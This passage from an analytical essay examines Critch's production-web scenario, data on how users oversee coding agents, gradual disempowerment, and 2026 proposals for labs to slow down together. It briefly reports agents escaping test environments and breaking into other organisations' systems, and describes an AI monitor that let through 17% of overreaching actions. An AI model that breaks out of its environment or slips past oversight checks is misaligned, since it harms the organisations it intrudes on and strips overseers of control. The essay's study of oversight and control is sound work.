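That is a fall of about 31%. For the share to halve, the economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold.

| Saving rate (average 99%) | Growth in the saver's wealth | Fall in the saver's share |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,890-fold | 31% |
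| 90% | 4,330-fold | 57% |
| 80% | 1,710-fold | 83% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 99% |

Even the person who spends half their income ends up 105 times richer, though with almost none of the world's influence, so losing a competition for shares doesn't mean starving. Growing 10,000-fold also takes about 310 years at 3% a year, though only 35 years at 30%, a rate some people think AI could bring about. Christiano added that ordinary taxes move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this, and that war redistributes it even faster.

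He concluded that people could keep their values while giving up very little, provided that their machines worked for them. The calculation supports this if spending is the only disadvantage. But Critch was mostly worried about speed. A company that consults its board may earn lower returns than one that doesn't. By the same formula, if human supervision reduces a company's growth rate by 4%, its share falls by 31% while the economy grows 10,000-fold, as in Christiano's example. If supervision cuts the growth rate in half, the company grows only 100-fold and loses 99% of its share.

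So a good deal depends on whether keeping people in charge reduces a company's growth by a twenty-fifth or by half. Nobody has measured this across an economy. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that refusing to use AI at all would slow a company down considerably. They don't show that supervising AI would, since Anthropic's researchers were presumably still checking much of their agents' work.

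The calculation also assumes that the saver's property is safe. Christiano acknowledged this, and named insecure property rights and war as more likely ways for competition to cause harm. A person with 69% of their former share can live very well, but only if the people or machines that hold the rest continue to respect that person's property.

### Are people dropping their check-ins?

Agents offer a small, early test of Critch's mechanism, because users can choose how often an agent must stop and ask. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) contains some of the best data. Anthropic's researchers analysed nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents through its API, as well as Claude Code sessions. They used Claude to classify the tool calls by risk and by how involved a person seemed to be.

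New users of Claude Code let it act without asking them to approve each step in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping. They seem to have kept overseeing Claude, but by watching and stepping in when something looked wrong instead of approving everything in advance.

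Among the longest 0.1% of turns, the time agents worked unsupervised rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If employees intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes, they didn't lose control of it.

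Among customers' agents, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were involved in 67% of tool calls for the most complex goals, where one might want them most, and 87% for the simplest. Claude's judgements about whether a person was involved may be wrong in places, and people outside Anthropic can't check them against the original records.

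Other evidence from the same period suggests that people supervised agents fairly closely. In the December 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. These figures are old for this field, and they predate the personal agents of summer 2026, which are designed to keep working while their owners sleep.

Frequent approval may not mean much. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its requests for permission, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" in which another AI model decides whether an action is safe enough to allow. In Anthropic's tests, that model let through 17% of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A machine had taken over part of the check-in, much as in Critch's story, although a check that catches 83% of such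 actions may well be better than a person who approves requests without reading them.

None of this shows that competition was the reason. In Critch's mechanism, each board drops its check-ins because rivals have dropped theirs, though it would prefer that everyone kept them. A programmer who turns off approvals may just find them tedious, and would turn them off even without competitors. Researchers could separate these explanations in two ways, neither of which seems to have been tried. They could ask users whether they would supervise more closely if their competitors had to do the same. They could also compare industries, since if competition is the cause, supervision should fall fastest where companies compete hardest on speed.

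In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Neither the labs nor their customers or rivals had asked for this, so the incidents fit Kosoy and Christiano's account, in which the trouble starts with systems that don't do what their developers want. The labs noticed and responded, but an industry that repairs faults after each incident and then continues could be safe for a long time without anyone knowing whether the next repair will be enough. That depends on whether the faults of more capable agents remain visible and fixable, and no one can tell that from the incidents so far.

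### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, is the most developed successor to Critch's story. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in AI abilities. It considers the economy, culture and the state together, whereas Critch concentrated on companies.

The argument starts from why these institutions serve people. They do so partly because people vote and shop, but also because they have needed people to do the work. Companies need employees, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Culture has needed human writers and audiences. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, and then has less reason to serve them.

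States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens' work can often ignore them, and many do. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar on a larger scale, in which institutions also weaken one another's safeguards. Voters normally use the state to restrain companies, but companies that no longer need workers might use their wealth to influence the state, and AI-made media might change what voters want. In the worst case, people would permanently lose the ability to secure their basic needs.

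This fills a gap in the production web scenario. Christiano asked why shareholders with loyal machines would end up with nothing. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that most people's security has always rested on being needed rather than on owning shares, so machines that are perfectly loyal to companies and governments could still leave the public with little power. The savings calculation doesn't answer this argument, because it assumes that the laws that let savers keep their wealth will stay in place.

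Critics have repeated the objection that Kosoy, Christiano and Shulman raised in 2021. If an AI system really worked for someone, it would notice that its owner was heading into a trap and help them avoid it. One of Kulveit's co-authors called this a good objection and agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, but still worried about races to the bottom. Another critic, responding to a related argument, thought coordination would be comparatively easy once alignment was solved, and cited the *AI 2027* scenario, in which an American and a Chinese superintelligence jointly design a third system to enforce a treaty between them. That scenario is also fictional, and its treaty binds the machines' makers only because the machines chose to keep it.

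The objection is stronger for people who have an AI system working for them than for people who don't. A shareholder or a president may get good warnings. Someone who has lost a job and never owned shares might get the same warning from a free assistant but have no way to act on it. Gradual disempowerment could then happen to most people while a few keep all the control they want. That would be a different disaster from the production web, where the board members lose as well.

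A second criticism is that people won't hand over so much. Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat AI as normal technology, expect organisations to adopt it slowly and to keep people in control, since a business can't rely on AI it can't control. Oil states also differ. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it became rich on oil, and it kept them, so a government that can ignore its citizens won't necessarily do so.

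The move to agents is an early step on the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but also on many paths that end well. An employer that buys an agent to file expense reports depends slightly less on its staff. The purchase has little effect on the staff's votes, and doesn't yet change the government's need for their taxes. The effects to watch for would appear outside the AI industry, such as a fall in the share of national income paid as wages, or governments raising most of their revenue from a few automated companies, which would make those companies much harder to regulate.

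## Can the companies change course together?

By early December 2026 the frontier labs had not changed course together, although most of their leaders said they wanted to slow down. None of the year's proposals for collective restraint, meaning limits that all the main competitors accept by agreement or by law, had yet forced a lab to slow down. The proposals were mostly about how fast labs develop more powerful models, and hardly anyone suggested that companies stop selling agents.

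Critch thought it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he suggests that when a group has a "fragile consensus", offering everyone a new interpretation of the plan may work better than pressing one person to go against the group. He suspected that some dangerous processes are similar, and that changing the structure around all the companies might be easier than reforming or shutting down one of them.

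A group has an obvious disadvantage, since every member can refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a 10% chance of agreeing to hold back alone and an 80% chance if its rivals would be bound too. If five labs decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the group is easier to move than the single lab. With ten labs it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and the advantage has almost gone. In general, the group is easier to move if

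*q*ⁿ > *p*

where *p* is the chance that one lab agrees alone, *q* is the chance that each agrees to a joint deal, and *n* is the number of labs. Critch's claim is therefore most plausible when there are few participants and each can trust the others to keep their word. (Real labs don't decide independently. One leader's agreement makes the next more likely, which helps the group.)

### Six attempts in 2026

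| Date | What was proposed | Who agreed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown | No other lab, as far as is publicly known | Nothing visible |
| 28 July | Employees asked the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development | More than 1,100 people at AI companies | No law, but Amodei took up the letter's title, "Pacing the Frontier" |
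| 12 September | Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside labs, then shared limits among democracies, then a global deal | Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators |
| 29 September | The White House proposed internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | The leaders of six companies | Voluntary promises |
| 9 November | The Paris Call included outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Six countries and ten companies | No deadlines or common risk limits |
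| 30 November | Amodei proposed a law to govern frontier labs | Leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation | No law so far |

The July letter contains some of the best evidence that competition affects the pace of development. Its signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They work at the labs, so they are well placed to know, but they also want a government to act, which gives them a reason to stress that companies can't act alone.

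In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he had come to support a slowdown. In 2023 it made little sense to him, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. Altman agreed. Musk replied only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out is not support for any particular policy.

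Anthropic committed to only the first of the three steps. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this meant letting outsiders watch, while slowing down always depended on somebody else. That was true of the September essay, although Anthropic later unilaterally delayed training a model.

Monitoring may matter more than it sounds, however, because a lab can't see what its rivals are training. Without some way to check, each lab has reason to doubt the others' promises. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the labs aren't giving the evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

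The two most important governments, the American and the Chinese, were unenthusiastic about the slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony. The two governments did take a smaller step together that autumn, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

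Trump then persuaded six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The signatories promised to check their models more carefully, but didn't promise to build them more slowly.

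OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, along with France and Canada, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China together have authority over nearly all the frontier labs.

In November Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one, and safety thresholds labs would have to meet before going further. Under his plan, the government could block a model that failed. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic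 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei still opposed any general pause. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, points out that there had been no new law in the eleven weeks since his first essay.

So far, the record doesn't support Critch's claim about groups. The leaders took less than a day to agree in public, but the only actual slowdowns, such as OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay, came from labs acting alone. However, eleven weeks is a short time to pass a law, and those labs slowed down by only weeks.

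### Is it legal to slow down together?

In 2021 Critch named antitrust law as an obstacle to bargains of this kind. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

The plaintiffs' complaint is that rival companies made a deal among themselves to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). If the plaintiffs win, a lab will still be free to slow down alone, which it says can't work, but it will need the government's help to coordinate with its rivals, which might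 work.

The plaintiffs also argue that progress would now be "slower than competition would otherwise produce". The process reading implies roughly the same thing about pace, but the plaintiffs count the extra speed from competition as a benefit to customers. Their lawyer nonetheless said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions, whereas Altman said work could start without one. The court has yet to decide whether a few supportive public statements amount to an agreement. By November, lawyers were advising labs in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

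*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work until adequate precautions were in place. The paper considered four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a formal agreement between developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. The legal requirement carries the least antitrust risk because it doesn't depend on rivals making a deal, but a legislature would have to pass it.

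### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, thought the labs could slow down without anyone's permission. On 13 September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead, since the two were the frontier by any reasonable measure. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". That sounds much like the sort of agreement that the subscribers sued over five days later.

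If only two companies matter, Critch's claim about groups looks much more plausible. With the invented 80% chance that each agrees, the chance that both do is 64%. But the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the American labs, so two companies could delay the industry only until others caught up.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules that would hurt their smaller competitors. An audit costs about the same for a large company as for a small one. If it cost $10 million, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of one quarter's revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend half of it. This objection is strong against rules that cover every company that adapts a small model for its own customers, but weaker against rules that apply only to labs training the most powerful models, because no start-up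 can afford to train one anyway. Amodei may want both safety and an advantage over competitors, so a commercial motive doesn't settle whether the rules are good.

### Limits on autonomy itself

Most of these proposals would leave agents on sale. Amodei's waiting period comes closest to restricting them. It would stop a lab from using its newest agents to help build their successors, but it wouldn't stop anyone from selling Muse or Claude Code.

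Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face objected to autonomy itself. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (February 2025), they ranked systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then decides which tools to use, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without limits set by people. Mitchell and her colleagues argued that people give up a little more control at each level, which increases the risks to safety, privacy and security. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people prevented a disaster by checking other sources.

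They accepted that partly autonomous agents could be worth the risk, and wanted clearer labels for levels of autonomy and reliable ways for people to override a system. It is hard to decide which products are too autonomous. Coding agents constantly write and run new code, usually within limits on what they can access or change, but those limits are easy to loosen. Hugging Face itself publishes free software for building agents that act by writing code.

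No law or frontier lab seems to have adopted the paper's proposal. The European Union's AI Act, passed before the paper appeared, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems but doesn't ban full autonomy. Suleyman's plan for superintelligence without much autonomy is similar in spirit, but Microsoft still sells agents. Even after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face itself, the labs mainly paused training and tightened security.

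Limiting autonomy is therefore a harder test of Critch's claim than slowing the pace of development, because the labs that want a general slowdown have shown no sign of wanting a deal to stop selling agents.

### Technologies that people did not pursue

There is little point in negotiating unless competition can be overcome. Katja Grace argued that it can in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She thought people who worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought, and she listed other technologies that people had held back, including human cloning and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI was an arms race, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build something that kills its own people too. A participant who understands the danger therefore has a selfish reason to stop.

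Her argument about arms races doesn't carry over to today's agents, because a lab that sells a coding agent makes a profit and survives. But her examples count against the general idea that people always build whatever is profitable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He thinks technology tends to develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation can change which direction that is.

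AI Impacts, Grace's research group, went on to study valuable technologies that people had declined to pursue. One case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. In 2020 such trials might have tested Covid vaccines with far fewer people. Tens of thousands volunteered, and the first company to finish stood to make billions. None of the leading manufacturers used the method to get its vaccine approved, and the first Covid challenge study began in 2021, when vaccines were already in use.

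So companies in a desperate race all refrained from using a faster method. However, no manufacturer could sell a vaccine without a regulator's approval, so a company would have gained little by using the faster method alone. AI agents need no such approval in the United States. The companies' restraint may also have done harm, since an earlier vaccine might have saved many lives.

Nuclear power is another of the group's cases. American utilities ordered well over 200 reactors by the late 1970s, cancelled about half of them, and then ordered almost none for three decades. France built enough to supply about 70% of its electricity. This suggests that an industry can stop expanding in one country and keep growing in another. But American reactors had become very expensive, so many utilities may have stopped ordering them simply because they no longer wanted them. Reactors are also hard to hide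 and take years to build, whereas a single Austrian developer released the agent OpenClaw.

Both cases suggest that restraint lasts when every competitor needs approval from a gatekeeper, such as a drug regulator or a licensing authority. A similar gatekeeper may be possible for frontier models, because training them takes enormous data centres, but not for agents built on models that anyone can download.

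### Does blaming the process excuse the companies?

Critics suspect that talk of a race serves to excuse a lab's managers, who may seem to bear little responsibility if any other lab would have done the same. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar excuse in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take his place. Williams doubted that this fact could settle whether George should take the job, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. If it did, nobody in a large enough group of willing chemists would be responsible for the weapons they made.

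If rivals would have sold agents anyway, a lab has little effect on whether people can buy one, but it still decides how much to test its agents, when they must ask for permission, and what to tell customers about the risks. OpenAI itself, for example, ran the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Leading labs also help write the rules they compete under, through lobbying and shared standards, so they are partly responsible for the competitive pressure they complain about.

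Amodei writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build" AI, so he doesn't use the excuse in its simplest form. But his view leaves him open to a different criticism, that someone with so much influence over the outcome should be willing to do more alone.

It would be equally unfair to ignore the pressure on managers. A manager whose company would go bankrupt if it delayed by a week is less free than one with a large lead and plenty of cash. Critch describes a disaster both as the work of many participants and as the result of the pressure on them. These descriptions are compatible, so someone can blame the managers for their choices and still want to change the conditions they work under.

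### Which remedies fit which reading?

The process reading favours limits that apply to every competitor, with some way to verify that each is keeping to them. The demand reading favours what governments usually do about useful but risky products, which is to make companies pay for harm and to write separate rules for hospitals, banks and so on. The better remedy often depends on the particular harm:

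| Problem | Liability and sector rules | Shared limits and verification |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | Usually enough, since the customer knows whom to blame | Hardly needed |
| Agents make software slightly less secure everywhere | Liability is weak because the harm is hard to trace, though security standards would help | Common tests before release would help |
| A lab cuts its safety tests to keep up with a rival | May come too late | Required tests and outside evaluators |
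| Labs use agents to speed up the next model | No customer has been harmed | A waiting period for every lab |

Sacks relies on liability, arguing that labs already face huge claims if their products help with a damaging cyberattack. He also says that making models more predictable is "just giving customers what they want". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that liability grows with the harm a product does, whereas an audit has a fixed cost, which burdens small companies most.

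Liability is a weak deterrent against very large harms because a company can't pay more than it has. Amodei fears that a swarm of rogue agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If there were a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage and the responsible lab could pay at most $130 billion, the expected harm would be $5 billion but the lab's expected bill would be only $1.3 billion. Liability would then give the lab about a quarter of the incentive it ought to have. Compulsory insurance would close part of the gap. Liability works well for small harms, because the lab can pay for them in full.

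The remedies also overlap. Liability applies to all competitors, so it reduces the advantage a careless lab has over a careful one, which is also much of the purpose of a shared limit. Outside testing and incident reports would help courts work out who was at fault, and would let labs check that their rivals were keeping a promise. Amodei's November plan combines the two approaches. He wants regulation to leave existing liability intact, so that a lab could still be sued even if it had obeyed the new rules. A government that couldn't decide between the two readings could therefore start with reporting and testing, which are useful under either.

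### Critch's own choice

Besides shared limits, Critch also worked on AI for healthcare in the following years, and he explained why in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024). He was worried about what he called industrial dehumanization, in which industries gradually stop needing people and then stop serving them. This is the same process as the production web. Mines and factories could in principle keep supplying one another with no people left, but healthcare has no purpose without human patients. Critch hoped that building up industries like healthcare would help keep the economy tied to human needs.

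This remedy is unusual because it tries to give competition a better direction, rather than slow AI down or stop companies from competing. Critch's theory raises the question of how much difference any single participant makes, and that question applies here too. Hospitals are willing to pay for AI, so other companies would probably have built similar products without him. His choice makes a large difference only if his company does something the others wouldn't have done, or draws people and money into healthcare that wouldn't have gone there anyway.
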